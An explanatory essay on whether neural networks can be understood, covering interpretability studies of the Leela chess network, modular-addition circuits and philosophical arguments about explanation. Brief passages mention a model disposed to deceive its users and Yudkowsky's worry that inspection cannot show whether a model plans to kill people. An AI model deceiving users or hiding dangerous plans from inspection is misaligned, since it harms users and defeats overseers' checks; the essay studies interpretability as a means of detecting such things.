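# Can neural networks be understood? The arguments that they cannot, and what would test them

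## What would it mean to understand a neural network, or to be unable to?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has set, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Neural networks write text, recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and play chess at a very high level, but the people who build them generally cannot say how they do it. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does and how. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that figures most in this debate, explains behaviour through the network's internal parts and their causal roles. By September 2026 every leading AI laboratory had a team working on interpretability, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

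Some people think the effort to understand neural networks is bound to fail because a network is nothing but numbers, it is too complex for anyone to summarise, or human minds are too limited to take in what it has learned. Others, including Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expect better tools to remove the difficulty. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it is about what "understand" means.

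### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the output a is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, until the last layer produces the answer. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew each time.

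Training usually begins with random weights. The developers choose a measure of error, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text. A program then runs the network on an example, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody picks the value of any individual weight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

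Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose developers publish its networks, is a good running example because several teams have studied the same network in detail. The part they studied takes in a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and each layer has 24 attention heads that pass information between squares. The network is trained on games the engine plays against itself. In each position, a search program guided by an earlier version of the network tries out many continuations. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's probabilities come close to the share of the search spent on each move.

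Anyone can download this network, print every weight, and record every activation while it chooses a move, but that does not get them very far toward understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same situation for image recognition. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define the network, and training fills in millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of it, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that the learning rules are easier to understand than the trained network. One weight means little alone, since its effect depends on the activations that reach it and on everything downstream. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a network is fully transparent as mathematics, but its formula does not generally translate into statements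 about cats, dogs or whatever else the network deals with.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers look for units more meaningful than individual weights. One such unit is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, such as the fact that a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" for the pattern of activations that represents the property. The two uses raise different questions, because one can ask what a network represents without asking where. A feature also need not correspond to any single neuron.

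A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a small example. OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all weights are zero, then looked for the parts that choose the correct closing quotation mark in Python code, where a string must end with the same type of quote that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detect that a quote has opened and which type it is. An attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when the circuit's few connections were removed instead.

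Both of those tests are interventions, in which researchers change a weight or an activation to see what happens downstream. Interventions matter because an activation can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Amodei recounts that when researchers at Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of the company's models, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

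### Five grades of understanding

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. That is a workable definition for engineers. The dispute over whether understanding is possible at all needs a finer scale, because the sceptics do not all deny the same thing. A person might

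- know how the network came about: its data, its measure of error and its training procedure;
- predict its outputs on new inputs, by some route other than running it on them;
- explain one behaviour by the parts that produce it;
- establish that it has, or lacks, a given property;
- give a complete account of everything it computes.

It is tempting to read this as a ladder on which each rung includes the ones above it in the list. Leela shows otherwise.

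Its training recipe is public, and a student can learn it. The recipe leaves open how the finished network picks a move. The weights might hold a great many rules of thumb about what good positions look like, or they might carry out some calculation of what happens a few moves later, and before anyone looked inside, both possibilities fitted what people knew. (Knowledge of the recipe has limits of its own. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the training mechanism does not make the learning process itself clear.)

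Someone can predict what a network will do without being able to explain how it works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested a chess-playing network on 10,000 puzzles, each with one clearly winning line, and it solved 88.6% of them. A strong player who knows nothing about the network's internals can therefore predict its answer to such a puzzle almost nine times in ten by working out the best move.

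Explaining a behaviour took more work. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker network does not. They asked whether Leela's choice of a first move depends on some internal trace of the same player's next move. For each puzzle, they made a near-copy of the position with one small change that strongly affected Leela's preferred move, and ran the network on both. Then they transplanted activations from the altered run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the player's next move would land lowered the odds of the right answer, on average, by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, no other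 square had nearly as large an effect.

They also found an attention head that carries information from that later square back to the square where the first move lands. A single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, controls this transfer. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect large enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. So in these positions the network does compute something about the future, and part of the path this information takes is known. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later traced information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the results varied widely between positions.

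Someone who predicted Leela's play from this mechanism alone would be wrong on thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues read off, layer by layer, which move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different and usually quieter move. The interventions that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar, though somewhat weaker, results in these positions, which suggests that look-ahead was still running normally. However, the late layers had shifted towards safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations against that tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

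It is harder to show that a network has a property when the property must hold in every case. A good set of examples is enough to show that the network sometimes computes future moves, which is all Jenner and colleagues claimed. Showing that it never misses a checkmate in two would require covering every position that has one. The network does miss some. Of the lost puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of those in two moves, and testing can establish this without any knowledge of the mechanism. The properties that matter most for safety tend to be "never" properties, such as a language model having no disposition to deceive its users.

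Nobody has a complete account of Leela. Jenner and colleagues could not explain why the square of the opponent's reply matters so much less, and Sandmann and colleagues do not describe how the weights produce the preference for safe play. Researchers also do not agree on what a complete account would be. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct division into parts. Lillicrap and Kording suggest what may be the most concrete standard, a language in which people could write a strong Go or image-recognition network as ordinary code, without training it.

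### Marr's three levels

An explanation can also be given at different levels. The vision neuroscientist David Marr set out three in 1982. The task level, which Marr called "computational", covers what problem a system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithm level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register. Its task is addition, because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow, such as that the order of the goods makes no difference, are the laws of addition. Its algorithm may be to add the digits from the right and carry, and its implementation may be cogs or transistors. In an earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio had counted four levels and called them nearly independent. This near-independence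 is useful to keep in mind because knowledge at one level does not automatically bring knowledge at another.

For Leela, the task is to give each move the weight that a long search would give it. The algorithm, as far as anyone knows it, includes working out a later move and using it to choose the first. The implementation includes one particular attention head.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models and point out that the task is the part people know best, because they wrote the training objective. Knowing the task can let us predict a model's behavior without looking inside the network. For example, a model trained to predict likely text should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the problem is no harder. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with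 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and with 17% accuracy when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

The task level can also mislead. On the puzzles that Leela loses in its late layers, the search used in training would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. A person reasoning from the task alone would therefore predict that move, but the network does not play it.

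### Four questions for any argument

The claim that nobody can understand a neural network is too vague to be true or false until we specify what degree of understanding is out of reach, for whom, for which networks, and with how much error allowed.

Whether we understand a network can depend entirely on how much understanding we require. "Nobody understands how Leela chooses its moves" is true if it means that nobody has a complete account, but it has been false since 2024 at the latest if it means that nobody can explain any part of the choice. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, calls the hope of complete explicability vain but allows partial interpretations. The paper therefore doesn't deny what Jenner and colleagues did, though a reader who remembers only its pessimism could think it does.

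The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person, and much of the later literature starts from his definition. A system is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, glosses as the elements that X could cite to explain what the system does. Because X must know all of these elements, a system stops being opaque only when X has something close to a complete account of it. Zednik adds that different people need different elements. A bank clerk who uses a program to assess loans must know what the inputs and the risk score stand for, while the engineer who maintains it must know which internal variables to change.

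"Whom" need not be a single person. Knowledge about Leela is spread across several teams' work, and a community can know things that no member holds in mind at once. People can also use machines. Amodei describes how Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one model and had an AI system work out what they mean. No one will read all 30 million labels, but a person could look up any of them. Whether that person understands the model depends on which grade of understanding is meant.

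Claims about whether neural networks can be understood also differ in which networks they cover. The claim that no possible network can be understood is refuted by a single counterexample, such as a network of three neurons with weights chosen by hand. The weaker claim that some possible networks defy any summary may be true, but it leaves open whether training ever produces one. Most people who worry about the question care about large trained networks. OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit comes from models that are far smaller than the leading ones and were trained specially to be easier to read, so it settles little about other networks.

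Error is the easiest of the four to forget. The chess player's method of predicting Leela fails on about one puzzle in nine, which is accurate enough for a spectator but not for an inspector who has to rule out a rare and dangerous output. An argument that a network has no exact short description may not rule out approximate ones, and a good approximation offered in reply may still be too inaccurate for the inspector.

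### Kinds of "cannot"

"Cannot" is ambiguous too. Lillicrap and Kording end their paper with several possibilities. People may yet come to understand a network trained on a complex task. It may be impossible, in which case researchers might start looking for a proof. Or it may be impossible for humans but possible for a more capable mind, perhaps one created by future AI technology. Another possibility is that an explanation exists and humans could understand it, but finding it would take more labour or computing time than anyone could provide. Researchers' lack of success so far is only evidence of impossibility, and its strength depends on how long and how well they have tried.

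Arguments that neural networks cannot be understood are of two sorts. An in-principle argument concludes that understanding is impossible whatever the effort, tools or time. It needs a proof, or at least premises that no discovery about actual networks could overturn. An empirical argument relies on what has been observed in trained networks, or on how research has gone so far, so new findings could overturn it. Arguments from past failure are empirical. So are most arguments that understanding would take too much work or computation, though mathematicians can sometimes prove that the amount required is unavoidable in the worst case. Arguments from the limits of human minds can be of either sort, depending on whether better tools could overcome those limits.

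Terms in the literature do not always follow this distinction. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Humphreys's stronger notion of essential opacity, on which something is essentially opaque to X when it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know all the relevant elements. That sounds like an in-principle claim, but Zednik reads the impossibility as practical, a result of the person's limited time, money and computing power, and infers that better techniques can reduce this opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls a system opaque in principle when no human, user or developer, may be in a position to understand it, and finds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in this way in core aspects of their training and functioning. A critic and a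 defender of interpretability could both accept that claim, the critic as describing a permanent barrier and the defender as describing people who do not yet have the right tools.

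## If a network is only numbers, is there anything in it to understand?

The simplest in-principle argument starts from the undisputed fact that a trained network is a list of weights and a recipe for multiplying and adding them, and that this arithmetic fully accounts for every output. Saying that a network "represents the Golden Gate Bridge" or "looks ahead" therefore seems to add nothing to the arithmetic. Nobody put those descriptions into the network, and no step of training favoured weights that people could put into words. On this view, a higher-level description must either restate all the arithmetic, which makes it no shorter, or leave some out, which makes it strictly false. Either way, it reflects only how the observer talks and tells us nothing about the network.

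This argument usually comes with the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made popular. (A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, the form in which networks store their weights.) Yudkowsky uses the phrase to describe present ignorance and its risks, although people often repeat it as if it settled whether understanding is possible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows what goes on inside the matrices, and that pictures of where a model directs its attention cannot tell us whether it was planning to kill people. This assumes there is a fact about what the model was planning, so there is something to understand. Yudkowsky adds that even finding out would not be enough, because knowing that one system has a dangerous plan does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one.

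### Absent facts and hidden facts

The claim that a network is only numbers can mean that nothing true can be said about how it works beyond its individual weights and activations. That would be a reason to stop looking for higher-level facts. The claim can also mean that such facts exist but a printout of the weights does not show them, which would not be a reason to stop.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a version of the second. The facts at Marr's implementation level determine everything else about a network, but a person can know all of them without having worked out the rest. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose and then look for.

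The argument for the first claim also applies to ordinary software. Once compiled to run on a computer, a program is a long list of numbers, and the processor's arithmetic accounts for every output. Yet a spreadsheet program does sort columns, and someone who has lost the original code can work that out from the compiled version. In an online exchange about a long list of arguments against mechanistic interpretability, one commenter objected that the list proved too much, since at least six of the arguments applied equally to any computer program. Programs can be understood in useful ways, so an argument that implies otherwise must contain a mistake. The mistake is to infer that no other description is true because the arithmetic description is complete.

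A sceptic can fairly answer that somebody wrote the sorting routine and the spreadsheet, so a higher-level description of each existed before the numbers did, whereas nobody wrote one for a network. The comparison with software shows that something made only of numbers can still be understood, but it gives no reason to expect that training produces anything orderly. For that we need to look at a trained network.

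### A network that adds on a clock

Addition modulo a number wraps around. On a clock, ten o'clock plus four hours is two o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind chatbots, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer almost all the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

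To find out what had changed, they used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They applied it to the table of weights that turns each input number into activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

This pattern led them to the algorithm. The network treats each number a as an angle wa on a circle and stores it as two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. The middle of the network then combines the values for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

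cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. The last part of the network then computes a score, cos(w(a+b−c)), for each possible answer c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. So 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 4 becomes 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87. The first identity gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.43 + 0.43, or about 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

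With 113 positions on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network separates the two by adding up scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak together at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. If the waves were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each pair and possible answer. A good fit does not show that the network computes this way, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512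 neurons with simple formulas built from waves of a single frequency, which raised the error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. If the account is right, ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, should carry the answer. Keeping only those ten halved the error, and removing only those ten made the network do worse than random guessing.

Someone with only the list of weights could calculate the effect of each of these changes, one at a time, but would have no reason to expect any of those effects. Nanda and colleagues also used the higher-level account to study training. When they tested earlier versions of the network on the five frequencies alone, they found that the adding mechanism was forming from about the 1,400th pass, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. At least one trained network therefore has higher-level facts that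 nobody designed into it, so the claim that none can have them is false.

### The Clock, the Pizza and later revisions

The account did not survive unchanged. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the algorithm above the Clock. It requires multiplying one input's values by the other's, which the transformer's attention mechanism makes possible. When they held attention constant, the network instead averaged the two points on the circle and worked out in which direction the midpoint lay. Its score for an answer c is

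|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. They called this the Pizza, because it sorts midpoints into slices.

With a single circle, the Pizza algorithm fails on the sum 10 + 4 on a twelve-hour clock. The two numbers lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, the extra factor is cos 90° = 0, and every answer scores zero. Networks of this type compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of its sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. On a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

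The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. So an explanation can fit most of a network's output even if it describes the wrong algorithm.

Later work extended the account and changed its details. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied it to other operations from group theory, a branch of mathematics that covers both clock addition and the reshuffling of objects. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for a single abstract algorithm behind variants that had come to seem unrelated. For example, simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers, while transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as combining waves by a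 kind of majority vote.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained to add. Their weights formed patterns closer to square waves than smooth ones, and the shift of the wave for the answer was the sum of the shifts for the two inputs, as angle addition requires. Some of the networks had trained on data with so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers read the shifts off the weights of these failed networks and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. The failed networks' weights therefore contained structure that their behaviour did not show. This also means that finding traces of an algorithm in a network's weights does not establish that the algorithm produces the network's behaviour.

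Researchers still use the test that separates the Clock from the Pizza, which measures how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues' Clock network scored 0.85, their Pizza network scored 0.17, and they counted anything below 0.6 as a Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the measure to networks trained under several different learning rules, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990. It is less clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts the evidence from interventions but points out that training doesn't have to produce waves just because waves can solve the task.

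An analysis can miss a pattern that is present in a network's weights. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested an algorithm much harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the weights with the wrong waves, ones that followed the numbers' usual order. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitably chosen number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis put the numbers in order of their exponents, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into neat groups. The network was turning multiplication into addition. The weights had not changed, so the earlier failure to find a pattern had been weak evidence that there was none.

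### Can any object run any program?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that higher-level explanations of a network may be too easy to find. If many incompatible explanations fit equally well, choosing one reflects a preference rather than a fact about the network.

Philosophers debated this question about computers and brains long before anyone asked it about trained networks. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type, one with a finite list of states, rules for moving between them, and no input. Suppose the program's states go A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so its conditions in four successive minutes, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, are all different. If "A" means "s₁ or s₃" and "B" means "s₂ or s₄", the rock has gone through A,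 B, A, B. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the right structure. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to an object. If he is right, "this network adds angles" is no truer of Nanda's network than of the wall.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program also determines what would have happened in cases that never arose. If the machine had started in B, it would have gone to A, but Putnam's definition does not guarantee that the rock would have done the same. Chalmers conceded that this requirement is not enough, because an object containing a clock and a dial could satisfy it for any program without inputs. He therefore added a requirement about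 structure. The states of a real program have many parts, and each part must correspond to a separate part of the object. Every combination of those parts, including those that never occur, must then lead to the next state the program specifies. For any interesting program this is an enormous number of conditions, and a rock or a wall has practically no chance of meeting them by accident.

Interventions on networks test conditions of this type. Researchers transplant an activation from one run into another, which creates a combination of parts that would not otherwise have occurred, and check whether the network's behavior matches the proposed algorithm. Two papers from 2025 found that more than one explanation often passes these tests by the usual standards.

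### Counting the rival explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the evidence about a network supports only one explanation or several, a question known as identifiability. They studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and accept either. Both methods give the same outputs, so only the intermediate steps could show which one the network uses.

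Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then asked which logical step each neuron could be carrying out, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons where transplanted activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed this test, in a total of 159 different placements.

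As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Exclusive-or is close to the worst case for telling explanations apart. Leaving aside some added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so any yes-or-no step inside the network can respond to them in only sixteen ways, and different algorithms are bound to share many of these. A wrong explanation has far more chances to fail on Nanda's network, which has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers. In Méloux and colleagues' own experiments, the number of explanations fell significantly as networks were trained on more logical functions at once, then levelled off at four functions.

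The problem persisted in a more realistic task. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, a search of only the small last layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not help much, because that still left more than one candidate.

### Any algorithm in any network

The second result is more general. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, which formalizes the idea that a network carries out an algorithm when interventions on the two have matching effects. Features are rarely confined to single neurons, so researchers usually re-encode a layer's activations before they intervene. They apply a reversible function called the alignment map, change some of the re-encoded values, and convert the result back. Most work uses linear maps, which do little more than rotate the activations,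 but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when it can be any reversible function.

They proved that causal abstraction then becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs form a countable list, as texts do;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable;
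- in every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network gets the task right.

The second and third matter most. If a layer still distinguishes every input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and store it where the test measures it. If the layer can also produce every output, the map can convert an altered value back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme case of overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and learns nothing general.

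Such maps can also be learned in practice. In one experiment, small networks classified two pairs of items as alike if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the proposed algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the last one, which seems to show where the network does the computation, but with flexible maps they fitted every layer almost perfectly. Flexible maps even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

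A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. In a text where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. Of the models tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task. Yet with flexible maps, the algorithm correctly predicted the results of 100% of the interventions on untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the map must have been doing the task instead.

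This looks like Putnam's rock again, but Chalmers's first requirement does not exclude it, because the match holds under interventions. His second requirement would exclude it if "separate parts" meant separate groups of neurons, since a flexible map can blend all the neurons in a layer. But that reading would also exclude many explanations that researchers have good reason to accept, in which a feature is spread over many neurons. So the map must be limited in some other way, which causal abstraction does not specify.

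The same experiments suggest where to look for a limit. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A map that had found how the model keeps track of names should also work on names it wasn't trained on.

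### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard meant to rule out these trivial matches. According to their *Explanatory View Hypothesis*, networks that generalise to new cases contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so agreement on outputs is not enough. This is stricter than asking whether a circuit does the task on its own. But researchers must still translate between "the sum of the angles" and a list of activations to compare them, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem concerns how much of the match can come from the translation rather than the network.

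They also hold that there is a single ideal explanation to aim for. They support this with the "no miracles" argument, also from Putnam, which says that a scientific theory's success in predicting new things would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. The strength of this argument depends on how demanding the predictions are. It is persuasive for the five frequencies in Nanda's network, but not for the exclusive-or networks, where thousands of incompatible explanations pass all the tests and cannot all be roughly true.

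A further proposal, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, is that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. A weaker version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and explicitly offer no arguments for it, but they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true. The field is therefore relying on an assumption that a sceptic can reject without having to answer an argument for it.

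The companion paper is more useful for choosing between rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. A good explanation makes claims that tests could refute, is simple, and predicts data that nobody had when they devised it. It is also hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They define this through the quantity

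log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit makes this quantity smaller. The account of Nanda's network does well by this standard. Dropping one of the five frequencies would cost a lot of accuracy, and adding the unused sixth would make the account longer for little or no gain. The perfect match between an algorithm and an untrained language model does badly, provided that k(E) includes the complexity of the map. That condition is essential, because the algorithm itself looks just as simple whether it describes a trained model or a random one.

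Williams and colleagues doubt that we should look for a single true explanation. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without contradiction. Likewise, several ways of dividing a network into parts may all be legitimate, and we should judge each by how well it helps us predict the network's behaviour and intervene on it. This resolves some of the apparent conflicts between explanations, but not those that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. One such explanation can imply that a particular neuron computes "both inputs are 1" while another implies that it doesn't.

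### Predictions that rivals get wrong

Researchers can choose between rival explanations by carrying out an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. Zhong and colleagues did this for the Clock and the Pizza, which give the same answer to nearly every sum in normal use. The two give different results when a network is restricted to one circle and given two numbers on opposite sides of it. Méloux and colleagues' rival explanations passed every intervention on the list, but the list was short because the task was so simple. Repeating the count on networks like Nanda's, which allow much more varied tests, would be informative. If the number of surviving explanations fell towards one as the tasks became richer, the "too many stories" objection would apply mostly to toy examples, but if the number kept growing, the objection would be serious for large models too.

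Sutter and colleagues' results suggest two further checks. Researchers can fit the map on one set of inputs and test it on a different kind, such as inputs with unfamiliar names. They can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the method works just as well on the untrained copy, its success is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

*A Toy Model of Universality* and a 2024 paper by Stander and colleagues studied the same group-theory task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that the mechanisms contradict each other. If a new intervention refutes one of them, or shows that both describe parts of a larger mechanism, this is an ordinary scientific dispute. To support the sceptic, two short explanations of a network would have to contradict each other with no possible intervention that could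 tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict exactly the same observations. Physicists use both, and few people conclude from this that classical mechanics isn't understood.

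## Can something so large and complex have a short explanation?

The account of Nanda's adding network fits on a page because adding on a clock is a simple task. A large language model has learned much of what people have written down, and a true account of it might have to be nearly as long as the model itself. Proponents of this argument, called the argument from irreducible complexity, accept that networks contain higher-level facts but think there are too many for anyone to take in.

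Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue against a short explanation by comparing file sizes. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in short-term memory has to fit into about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times shorter than the weights. If anyone could write such a paragraph, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far simpler and cheaper to run. They add that a summary loses the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and accidents often happen in those situations.

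Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to try to understand AI, but to start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing molecules. Their argument from complexity is aimed at accounts of the mechanism that are both complete and short. The point about simpler models applies only to an explanation that could replace the model. The account of how OpenAI's small model closes quotation marks is short, but it could not replace the model, so the point does not apply to it.

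Lillicrap and Kording had made a similar case in 2019 by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play would need. The rules also have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable Go games. A rule that excluded half of these would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, so it would hardly help. They expect systems with a broad range of human abilities to be even harder to compress than Go programs.

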